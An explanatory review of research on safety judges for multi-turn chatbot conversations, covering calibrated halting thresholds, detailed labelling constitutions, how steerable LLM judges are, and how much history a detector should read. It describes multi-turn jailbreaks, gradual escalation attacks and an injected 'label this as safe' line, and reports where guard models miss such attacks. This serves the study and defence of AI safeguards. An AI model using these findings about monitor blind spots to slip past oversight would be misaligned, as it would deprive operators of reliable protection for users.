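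Errors within a conversation are usually correlated, which lowers these figures. Suppose all the false flags fall on 5% of users, such as nurses asking about overdoses, and the judge has a 20% chance of flagging each of their messages. The average false-flag rate is still 1% a turn, but after 20 turns the judge has flagged only 4.9% of harmless conversations, because it keeps flagging the same people. Fewer conversations are flagged than if errors were independent, but almost everyone in this group is flagged at least once.

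Most conversations are short, as they are in WildChat, so a service's average false-flag rate would stay well below the 20-turn figure. But its most active users would receive most of the false flags.

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, judged 2,400 conversations in two ways. They either gave the detector the whole conversation at once or scored each turn separately and flagged the conversation if any turn looked malicious. With OpenAI's moderation service, scoring turns separately raised the false-positive rate from 6.2% to 23.9% and cut the share of missed attacks from 88.6% to 70.9%. With ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, false positives rose from 10.0% to 19.6% and misses fell from 83.5% to 77.5%. The extra chances to flag a conversation may not explain all of these changes, because scoring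 turns separately also removed their context.

### Setting the threshold on whole attacks

For the same reason, it may make sense to choose a threshold based on what happens over a whole conversation, as Conf-Guard does. After each turn, the system scores the conversation so far, and a low score means an attack is likely. If the score is at or below a threshold λ, the system withholds the latest reply and ends the conversation.

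Suppose an attack scores 5.1, 4.0, 4.4, 2.2 and 0.9 over five turns, and the chatbot's first harmful reply comes at turn 4. With a threshold of λ = 3, the system halts at turn 4, before the user can read that reply, but with λ = 1 it doesn't halt until turn 5, after the user could have read it. The critical threshold for this attack is 2.2, the lowest value that halts it in time.

To choose λ, the operator collects *n* attack conversations and labels the first harmful reply in each. Let *H*(λ) be the number of these attacks that the rule halts in time, and let γ be the share of future attacks that the operator wants to stop. Conf-Guard uses the smallest λ that satisfies

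*H*(λ) / *n* ≥ (*n* + 1)γ / *n*.

A smaller λ halts fewer conversations, so this is the most lenient threshold that meets the condition. The theorem states that, for a new attack,

P(the rule halts the attack in time) ≥ γ.

It holds for any score, however poor, as long as the operator chose the score without using the calibration attacks. It also requires the *n* calibration attacks and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

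If all *n* + 1 attacks are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new attack is equally likely to be in any position when they are ranked from lowest critical threshold to highest. Let *k* be (*n* + 1)γ rounded up. The chosen λ is the *k*th lowest critical threshold among the calibration attacks, so the rule halts the new attack in time if it is in one of the first *k* positions. The probability of that is *k* / (*n* + 1), which is at least γ.

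Exchangeability applies to whole conversations, so an attacker can change tactics between turns without violating it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet the condition by hiring red-teamers at random from a pool to attack the chatbot.

For a target of 95% and 60 calibration attacks, (60 + 1) × 0.95 is 57.95, so the rule must halt 58 of the 60 in time and can miss the two hardest. With 19 attacks, it must halt all 19. With 18, the formula gives 18.05, which is more than the number of attacks, so the rule sets λ to infinity and halts every conversation before the first reply. A 99% target needs at least 99 attacks.

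Zhang and colleagues tested the halting rule mainly on conversations in which one language model attacked another, using 13 strategies across ten topics. They also tested it on the human-written attacks in MHJ. Each turn's score combined a guard model's estimate of how likely the turn was to be a jailbreak with a measure of how much it differed from ordinary harmless turns. They found no violation of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, guard model and timing of the check. They also counted an attack as stopped when the chatbot refused it without help, so the guarantee covers the chatbot and the halting rule together.

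### What the theorem leaves open

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that its true rate can fall below the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of that rate. For a threshold that halts 58 of the 60 calibration attacks, the distribution is Beta(58, 3), which has a mean of 95.1%. There is still a 42% chance that the true rate is below 95% and about a 5% chance that it is below 90%. To be 95% confident of stopping at least 95% of attacks, the operator would have to choose a threshold that halts all 60.

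The guarantee also applies to only one conversation at a time. If an attacker starts 20 conversations and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, and those later attempts would not be exchangeable with the calibration attacks.

The theorem does not limit how many harmless conversations the rule halts, so a rule that halts every conversation would satisfy it. On attacks built from MHJ prompts, with a chatbot instructed to comply, the best version of Conf-Guard missed 47% of attacks when the threshold allowed it to halt 5% of harmless conversations, and 19% when the threshold allowed 15%. Catching 95% of these attacks would therefore require halting more than 15% of harmless conversations.

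*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows the same problem with a different detector. The researchers set its threshold to catch 90% of attacks in a benchmark, then ran the detector on about 1,000 ordinary multi-turn chats. It flagged 11.6% of them with one version of the benchmark and 20% with another. An earlier detector, whose threshold was set on a different dataset, had flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample.

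An operator can choose to limit false alarms instead. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same halting rule but calibrate it on safe conversations, so that the chance of any false alarm during a safe conversation stays below a chosen level. One version meets this limit on average, and a stricter one meets it for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets. With Llama Guard's scores on multi-turn attacks by human red-teamers, the method kept false alarms within the limit, but the share of unsafe conversations it caught levelled off below 80%. Calibration lets the operator trade false alarms against missed unsafe conversations, but reducing both requires a score that better separates safe conversations from unsafe ones.

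New kinds of attack are harder to handle because they violate the exchangeability assumption. An average can also hide complete failure against one family of attacks if the calibration set contains few examples of it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore recommends reporting recall separately for each family, at a strict false-positive limit measured on realistic traffic.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of new attacks by calibrating on ten of their 13 attack strategies and testing on the other three, including Crescendo, which escalates gradually. The guarantee held for most of the guard models but failed with Llama Prompt Guard 2. This was a fairly mild test because the same language model wrote both sets of attacks, on the same ten topics and against the same chatbot. Attacks invented after the operator has set the threshold could differ much more from the calibration data.

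## Experiments that change the written rubric

Moving a threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms, while rewriting the policy can change which conversations a judge treats as harmful. Researchers test this by giving a judge the same text under different policies and comparing the verdicts. Two such studies, published a month apart in 2026, seem to contradict each other. In one, a long, detailed policy brought judges from different companies into near-complete agreement. In the other, verdicts mostly stayed the same when the policy changed.

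### A constitution for one category

Most published safety policies define a category such as harassment in a sentence or two. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue that such short definitions leave gaps, which models fill from their training and people fill from habit. They work at Cisco AI Defense, which sells safeguards for AI systems. They propose writing a constitution, or detailed definition, for each category. Developers have used constitutions to train classifiers, but in this paper the judge reads the category's whole constitution every time it labels a conversation. The labels are for training and testing other detectors, so the experiments don't show how well such a judge would work as a live safeguard.

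The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines in ten parts, beginning with reference data and a short definition. The third part sets out three required elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour, meaning abuse that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The judge follows a flowchart to check them in order and should not flag the conversation if any is missing. A request to write a bomb threat with no identifiable target, for example, doesn't count as harassment, though it may break the rules of another category.

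Under the fourth part, the judge assesses the whole conversation, so evidence can build up over several turns. The other six parts are a list of behaviours such as stalking, a setting for how readily to flag doubtful cases, definitions of intent and content, boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples, and rulings on edge cases.

Many of the rulings come from cases where models give different verdicts. The team finds these cases by running models from several companies on real conversations. An AI assistant traces each difference to a passage in the constitution and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

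### Separate labels for intent and content

Each constitution requires two yes-or-no labels. The intent label records whether someone is trying to cause or obtain harm. The content label records whether harmful material appears anywhere in the conversation. The following examples show the four combinations for harassment.

| Intent | Content | Example | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
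| Yes | No | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses | Someone tried and failed |
| No | Yes | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person | Harmful material got in although the user didn't seek it |
| Yes | Yes | The chatbot writes the defamatory message | A safeguard failed |
| No | No | A user asks how companies handle harassment complaints | There is nothing to act on |

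The operator of a consumer chatbot may only need to keep harmful content from reaching users, while a company's security team may want a record of everyone who repeatedly seeks it, including people the chatbot refused. A single "unsafe" label can't serve both because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests the chatbot refused from those it answered.

Intent is the label that matters for a judge of harmful requests, but it is harder to assign than the content label because it depends on a purpose the user may not state. The content label doesn't show who supplied the material. If a user pastes in a threat and asks the chatbot to sharpen it, both labels could be positive even though the chatbot refused. Two positive labels therefore indicate a failed safeguard only if the system produced or retrieved the material.

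### Longer definitions and closer agreement

Berlin and Swanda compared six definitions for each of three categories: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Four came from published sources (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, and the AILuminate and AEGIS taxonomies). The other two were a paragraph of their own and the full constitution.

Each judgment takes a single model call with a three-message prompt. The first message gives the model the role of a content moderation expert, names the category and specifies the output. The second contains the constitution, and the third contains the conversation. Markers surround both documents, and the first message includes an instruction to ignore any commands inside them, so that a user can't get a safe verdict by writing "label this as safe" in the chat. The prompt ends with instructions to find the relevant rules, apply each one,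 check the result against the examples, and revise it if a rule or example contradicts it. The judge returns a reason of under 200 characters, the two labels and a confidence from 1 to 5.

The first experiment used 392 conversations from HarmBench, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The choice of definition hardly mattered for hate speech, where any two sources of labels disagreed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, different definitions led to different labels on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. That category ranges from film piracy to drug manufacture, which is too broad for a one-paragraph definition to establish which cases belong in it.

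Human annotators then labelled the same conversations using the full constitutions. The next table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which three raters did not all agree about intent. The three models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

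These are rates, and the actual counts for non-violent crime were about 118 and 33.

To test the constitutions on ordinary chats, the team drew 200 suspected harmful conversations and 1,000 probably harmless ones per category from WildChat. They weighted the results to match how common each kind is in real traffic. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once with the paragraph and once with the constitution. The following figures show the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each of the other models disagreed with Opus 4.6 about harassment intent.

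| Model | With the paragraph | With the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |

The paper's headline claim, that constitutions reduce disagreement by up to 57 times, comes from the GPT-5.4 Mini result. The smallest reduction was for Gemini on hateful content, where disagreement fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

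GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the GPT models, improved but remained well behind. When it and Opus disagreed on whether either label applied, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't in 93% of cases. Nano tended to react to harmful words and miss the exclusions that followed in the constitution. For instance, it treated fictional characters as real targets and counted scam-baiting, in which people waste a fraudster's time, as help with crime. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small model trained to read policies, did nearly as well as the large ones on most comparisons.

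### When judges agree on the wrong answer

These results show that judges became more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The first version of the harassment constitution, for example, excluded political criticism of public figures. Measured against human labels on HarmBench, it missed 65% of the harassment, or 26 conversations. In 17 of these, the user wanted fabricated, defamatory material about a named politician. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Judges that applied the exclusion faithfully could have agreed with each other on all of these conversations and still been wrong by the annotators' standard.

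Later revisions raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.65. The constitution still missed 48% of the conversations that annotators labeled as harassment, or about 19 of 40.

Measured disagreement also tends to be lower when judges flag fewer conversations. If two judges each flag a random 3% of conversations, they will disagree on about 58 in 1,000. If each flags a random 0.3%, they will disagree on about six, although they are no better at picking out the same conversations. The harassment constitution tells judges to flag only unambiguous cases, and one set of results had only 16 positives. Some of the 57-fold reduction probably comes from this effect.

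The comparison with people has a different weakness. Berlin and Swanda use their own constitution as the standard, so an annotator who departs from it counts as mistaken. One of their examples is a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and they note 100 similar cases. The constitution classes piracy as non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag the request. If the annotators split this way in all 100 cases, and the one who flagged them was among the three people compared, piracy would account for most of the 118 disagreements. A short briefing on that rule might have closed much of the gap. The annotators also tended to put each conversation in a single category, whereas the models judged each category in a separate call.

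The three largest models still disagreed on 191 verdicts in WildChat. The team checked a sample by hand and judged most of the cases ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the constitution. In one case, a user wanted to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own machines "for learning" and make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus accepted the educational purpose, but the other five models flagged the request. More rules may not settle such cases, because the answer depends on how suspicious a judge should be of the user.

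Cisco has not released the constitutions because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour. Outsiders can therefore copy the format but can't check the results with the same documents. The team also ran each judgment only once and didn't test which parts of a constitution produced the improvement.

### Policies that contradict the judge's training

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, of which ten were general-purpose models and three had extra training for safety classification. They measured two properties. Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives extra information about the text. Steerability is the share that change when the policy changes. For judge *j* and *N* texts,

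Sens(*j*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**{*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ | *s*) ≠ *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ | *s*)}

Steer(*j*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**{*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ | *s*′) ≠ *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ | *s*)}

Here *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ | *s*) is the judge's verdict on text *x*ᵢ under policy *s*, *c*ᵢ is the extra information and *s*′ is the changed policy. The term **1**{…} equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Both formulas count every change, right or wrong, so a judge that answered at random would look very steerable. The team therefore also reports accuracy and F1.

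The researchers tested context-sensitivity with 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, which was close to the end of many judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average. The gain was 0.09 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained words rare in web text.

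Performance barely changed when the team shuffled the explanations so that each request came with one written for a different request, so irrelevant information did little harm. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give a judge background material, although a short, unrelated note is much less distracting than a long conversation.

Changing the policy had less effect than it should have. The standard policy covered five categories, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and allowed neutral information about them. Under one variant, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of the five categories was unsafe, even a question about where to find support for self-harm. On the multilingual requests, the variants should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but judges changed only about 5%. Removing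 the policy shifted average accuracy by at most two percentage points, so the standard policy evidently added little to what the judges had learned in training.

Most judges could follow an odd instruction when it had nothing to do with safety. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, they classified more than 95% of sports-related texts correctly. The team then applied the same policy to the multilingual requests, none of which mention sport, so the correct verdict was always "safe". Most judges usually got this right, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of the verdicts wrong.

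Alloula and colleagues explain these results in terms of priors, the expectations a judge acquires in training. A judge that has learned to associate a kind of request with "unsafe" needs strong evidence to change its answer, and a line in the prompt may not be enough. If so, removing the association should make the judge easier to steer. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and deleted every mention of safety from the prompt, steerability more than doubled.

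This supports the explanation, but the neutral prompt also had a clearer layout, which may account for some of the improvement. It gave a separate rule for each label under each topic, whereas the safety prompt gave one general rule followed by descriptions of the categories.

More changes also didn't always improve the verdicts. With the first variant on the multilingual requests, neutral labels raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, from 57.5% to 68.1%. With the stricter variant, when judges also read the chatbot's reply, neutral labels lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is about chance. An operator who wants to use neutral labels should first test them on the actual policy.

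### How both results can hold

One possible explanation is that a detailed policy can decide borderline cases, where the judge has no strong prior, but does not override a strong prior. Many of the exclusions in the Cisco constitutions, such as fiction without a real target or hostility towards the chatbot, seem unlikely to conflict with a judge's priors, while the variants from Alloula and colleagues require judges to contradict something they learned in safety training. This is a hypothesis, since neither study gave the same judges both kinds of policy.

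The experiments also differed in how much reasoning they allowed. Berlin and Swanda ran the models with extensive reasoning and asked them to check their verdicts against the examples. The other study's prompts required judges to answer with only the label. Reasoning may account for part of the difference in results.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the part of the hypothesis about borderline cases. It compares models' verdicts on posts from the social network Bluesky with labels the researchers assigned by hand. Adding the platform's reasons and enforcement rules to bare category descriptions raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts models flagged, yet 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same. Because harmful posts are rare, a judge that goes from flagging 8% of posts to flagging 4% may change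 only 4% of its verdicts. The extra detail appears to have brought verdicts on a small group of doubtful posts closer to the human labels.

The F1 figures come from a random sample of 1,000 posts, only about 27 of which were unsafe. The models judged each post without its surrounding thread. The study also suggests that safety training can make a judge harder to steer. On this sample, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's full policy. The general-purpose model that Meta derived it from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

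In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found much larger effects from changing only the policy. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions rather than chats. The lenient policy covered the same risks as the strict one but replaced phrases such as "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, almost always from unsafe to safe.

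That result seems to conflict with the 5% that Alloula and colleagues measured, but it fits the hypothesis reasonably well. The lenient policy moved the line between safe and unsafe for each risk without making a whole category safe. Weng and colleagues also oversampled cases where strict and lenient human labels differ. These cases made up half of their main sample from this dataset, but only about 10% of the dataset itself. The test is only partial, because the team didn't try a policy that reverses what judges learned in training.

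The same study shows that verdicts can change with a policy's wording even when its meaning stays the same. When the team moved a policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front, three of the four smaller judges changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts beyond the normal variation between identical runs. Human annotators had confirmed that the meaning was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and larger model, showed no change beyond that variation. An operator who edits a policy should therefore check whether a change in verdicts comes from the new rule or from its placement.

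Training can also make a judge more steerable. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on contradictory policies. The training data labels the same post as a violation under one policy and acceptable under another, so the model can't succeed by learning a fixed idea of what is harmful. On policies and posts absent from its training data, it reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. On an outside test of hate speech, both scored 84%.

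The two lead researchers work at Zentropi, the company that released the model, and most of the tests were the team's own. The method also needs policies clear enough that independent readers reach nearly the same verdicts, so the team left out criteria that require inferring an author's intentions. The results are promising for content labels, but they don't show whether the method would work for intent.

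### Policies with exceptions and conditions

A judge can accept a policy and still misapply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 multi-turn conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The easiest policies contained about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The hardest had about 33 rules, written in terms of an invented framework that no model could know from training.

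GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model (120 billion parameters) scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. The test was strict because a typical conversation broke five to seven rules and a single error counted as failure. A judge could miss a rule and still correctly call the conversation unsafe. Most of the reference labels came from a majority vote of language models, and human experts checked a sample.

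With independent rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. Once the rules had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply one because a phrase resembled its conditions, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. For example, a judge might see the word "executor" and apply the exception for people settling an estate when the user had mentioned an executor only in passing.

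Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score at the second level from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model's main difficulty was combining rules across a long policy. The method requires a separate judgment for every rule, so it may take too much compute for the checks that run most often.

The results on the invented frameworks complicate the argument about priors, because models did far worse on them than on the familiar policies even though, as with the policy on ball sports, they had no training to overcome. A weak prior may make a judge more willing to follow a policy, but the judge still has to work out what the policy requires, and more reasoning helped with this. GPT-5.5 did little better on independent rules at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. On a score that gives credit for nearly correct sets, it gained 5.5 points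 on policies with exceptions and 14.5 on the invented frameworks.

### One verdict from many categories

Most safety systems combine several kinds of harm into one verdict, but judges agree more on some kinds than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared 300 requests about advice in regulated fields, such as finance and automated decisions about people, with 56 requests about violence and other overt harms. GPT-4o Mini answered all the requests, and the team translated the requests and replies from English into five other languages.

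Six judges, mostly small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained the chatbot's decision, included warnings, and took account of the cultural details in the request. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The English results were as follows.

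| Question | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Refused? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Included warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

For the safety of advice, 74% agreement is no better than chance. Two judges who each call a random 85% of replies safe will agree on about 75% of them (0.85² + 0.15²). Judges agreed much more about overt harm, and most about refusals of violent requests. They agreed least about the safety of advice and the cultural sensitivity of replies to violent requests. The pattern was much the same in the other languages.

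The judges also differed on whether the requests themselves were safe. Llama 3.3 called 81% of the English advice requests safe. Gemma 3 called only 13% of them safe, because it put most of them in a middle category for requests with both good and bad uses. None of the six judges called more than 8% of the violent requests safe.

Much of the disagreement about advice seems to concern what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies in this group unsafe, saying that a chatbot should not give such advice at all, while other judges accepted the same replies. Sometimes a judge described a safety problem when assessing warnings or helpfulness but still called the reply safe. The study has no reference labels, so it can't show which judges were right, and newer or larger models might agree more. It also gave the judges only brief questions. A constitution that specified when a chatbot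 may give financial advice might remove much of the disagreement.

Such differences are hard to detect when a system reports only "unsafe". Suppose 2% of a service's conversations seek help with violence and another 20% seek regulated advice. If two judges flag every violent request but only one also flags all regulated advice, they would report 2% and 22% of conversations as unsafe. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that one judge is far better at detecting dangerous users. Separate figures for each category would show that the whole difference comes from a policy question the operator left to the judge.

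## Experiments that change how much of the conversation the judge reads

Showing the judge more of the conversation under the same policy could help it catch more harm, because the history reveals what a user wants when no single message does. It could instead cause the judge to catch less, because every harmless message makes the harmful part a smaller share of the text, an effect researchers call dilution.

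Both predictions are plausible for the user who asked how to get into a former partner's account. The only warning sign is the angry opening message, which comes four routine exchanges before the question. If 40 exchanges came between them, the judge would have to detect one angry message among more than 80 harmless ones.

Context helps when a judge gets the relevant facts directly. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 scenarios in which an AI agent's usual cautious action becomes harmful because the situation has changed. In one, the agent would normally log a problem and wait for the engineer on call, but now has to stop a process immediately. A judge that read the proposed action and the current situation caught all 24 harmful actions and allowed all 24 correct ones. A chat transcript is a harder test because the relevant fact is mixed in with the rest of the conversation.

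### One guard model with and without history

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Conf-Guard halting rule, made the most direct comparison. They had the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 judge the current turn both with and without the earlier turns, so only the amount of history differed.

The team needed conversations with a label on every turn and found no suitable dataset, so they built six. In four of them, one language model attacked another. The attacking model received a topic, such as health or sport, and one of the 13 attack strategies. It wrote the user's messages and marked each one as harmless or as a jailbreak attempt. The answering model marked its own replies in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in two datasets, and GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5 in the other two. In one dataset of each pair, the answering model behaved normally, and in the other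 it had instructions to comply on the last turn of an attack. For the harmless conversations, the model playing the user asked for information about the topic.

The last two datasets use the human-written attacks in MHJ. MHJ contains no replies, so Gemini 2.5 Flash generated them, again in a normal and a compliant version. The harmless conversations come from WildChat.

Three people checked the labels in a tenth of the attack conversations from the compliant datasets. They agreed with the models' labels 95.5% of the time, and all three agreed with each other on 90.4% of turns. Some labels are still debatable. In a published example, the user asks about sports rivalries and then about "unorthodox" ways of unsettling opponents. The reply mentions fans who let off fireworks outside a visiting team's hotel, and the dataset labels this reply a successful jailbreak. Llama Guard 3 first flagged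 the conversation four turns later, when the user asked how to frame an athlete with a deepfake. The late flag counts as a miss, but someone who thought the fireworks reply was harmless would judge the delay less severely.

The next table gives the percentage of attacks that each version missed when its threshold halted 5% of harmless conversations. In the "prompt and reply" columns, the judge reads each reply before the user does and has to halt the conversation before the first harmful reply reaches the user. In the "prompt only" columns, it decides before the chatbot answers and has to halt the conversation at the first malicious message.

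| Attacks and chatbot | Prompt and reply, no history | Prompt and reply, with history | Prompt only, no history | Prompt only, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, normal | 22.6 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 86.1 |
| Gemini, compliant | 47.6 | 73.1 | 59.1 | 86.5 |
| GPT, normal | 22.1 | 42.8 | 66.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT, compliant | 28.4 | 59.1 | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Human-written, normal | 40.7 | 37.2 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
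| Human-written, compliant | 68.5 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 76.4 |

On the four synthetic datasets, the judge's miss rate rose by 15 to 38 percentage points when it read the conversation history. Each test set had 208 attacks, so the margin of error on each figure is at most about seven points. Allowing more false alarms did not close the gap. On the compliant Gemini dataset, with replies included and a threshold that halted 15% of harmless conversations, the judge still missed 62% of attacks with history and 32% without it.

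On the human-written attacks, history made almost no difference. The share of missed attacks fell from 40.7% without history to 37.2% with it, or from 35 to 32 out of 86, and each percentage has a margin of error of more than ten points. The normal chatbot refused about half of these attacks on its own, so only 44 would have succeeded without a judge. The judge stopped nine of those without history and 12 with it. The other three comparisons on these attacks also differ by only one to three conversations.

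History hurts the judge's performance on the datasets with machine-written attacks but not on those with human-written ones. The difference could come from the attacks or from the harmless conversations that determine the threshold, which also differ between the two groups. The synthetic harmless conversations are polite requests for information, while WildChat contains whatever real users typed. The threshold for the human-written sets is also imprecise, since 5% of 86 harmless conversations is about four.

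The results suggest that giving this guard model the transcript is unlikely to improve it. They are weaker evidence about larger judges, because a model with 1 billion parameters may be too small to keep a question about the latest turn separate from the rest of its input.

Reading the latest reply helped more reliably than reading the history. The measure here is the share of attacks in which the user received a harmful reply, again with 5% of harmless conversations halted. Without history, letting the judge read the reply as well as the prompt lowered this share on all six datasets. The largest drop was from 57.7% to 22.6%, on the normal Gemini dataset, and the smallest was from 41.9% to 40.7%, on the normal human-written one. On the synthetic attacks, the last exchange was therefore the best of the four scopes the team tried with this model.

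### A sliding window over the user's messages

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, varied the amount of text in smaller steps. Their detector uses an earlier method called GradSafe to measure a signal inside the chatbot it protects, rather than having a judge read a policy. Its input excludes the assistant's replies.

A gradient describes how small changes to a model's parameters would affect the probability of a given output. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after the user's text, as though the chatbot were about to comply, and computes the gradient for that word on a selected set of parameters. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the new gradient *g*(*x*) and *g*₀, the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts:

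score(*x*) = cos(*g*(*x*), *g*₀)

A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means that they are unrelated.

To apply this to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues slide a window over the user's messages *h*₁, …, *h*ₘ. For a window of *W* messages that ends at message *t*, the detector reads

*x*ₜ = *h*ₐ, …, *h*ₜ joined together, where *a* = max(1, *t* − *W* + 1).

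The conversation's score is the highest score of any window:

*S* = max {score(*x*₁), …, score(*x*ₘ)}

With five messages and a window size of *W* = 3, the windows contain message 1 alone, then messages 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With *W* = 1, the detector scores each message separately. At the other extreme, it joins all the user's messages and scores them once.

With a window of one, the detector still reads every message the user wrote, but one at a time, whereas a judge shown only the last message never reads the earlier ones. The experiment therefore tests whether reading messages together helps, not whether a system can safely ignore the early ones.

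The attacks were the 537 conversations in MHJ. The harmless set was 2,000 WildChat conversations, chosen to have a similar distribution of lengths. The table gives the AUROC with gradients from two chatbots.

| User messages read together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

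On Llama, adding context steadily weakened the detector. Going from one message to three lowered the AUROC by 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.064). The gap between scoring messages singly and scoring them all together was widest in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUROC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for all of them. The AUROC also fell, from 0.80 with one message to 0.70 with seven, for attacks that MHJ classifies as hiding their intention, although history might be expected to help most with these.

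Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, with each harmless message pulling the gradient away from the unsafe direction. This fits the Llama results, but simple dilution doesn't easily explain another experiment in the same paper. The team tried three ways of using the surrounding context as a baseline and removing its contribution from the score. This should have helped if harmless messages only added noise, but the AUROC with three-message windows fell from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72. The researchers suggest that the correction removed part of the unsafe signal along with the harmless context.

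The explanation also doesn't apply to Qwen, where reading all the messages together gave the highest AUROC. That advantage has little practical value, however. At a 10% false-positive rate, where flagging conversations at random would catch 10% of attacks, the detector caught 9.7% when it read all the messages together and 14.5% when it read them one at a time.

### Escalating attacks and missing replies

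The gradient detector failed completely against gradual escalation, where history should help most. Sheta and colleagues used an automated version of Crescendo to pursue 200 harmful objectives from HarmBench against Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded in 149 cases, after about three user messages on average. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacker's prompt grew too long, so the main analysis leaves them out.

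The detector's AUROC for separating the successful attacks from the same WildChat conversations was 0.50 with one message, 0.31 with three and 0.32 with all of them. A figure below 0.5 means that the detector usually gave the attacks lower scores than ordinary chats. The attacks, which weren't designed to evade the detector, began with neutral questions about history, fiction or policy, and the harmful material mostly appeared in the chatbot's replies. Since the detector didn't read the replies, a longer window only added more harmless-looking questions.

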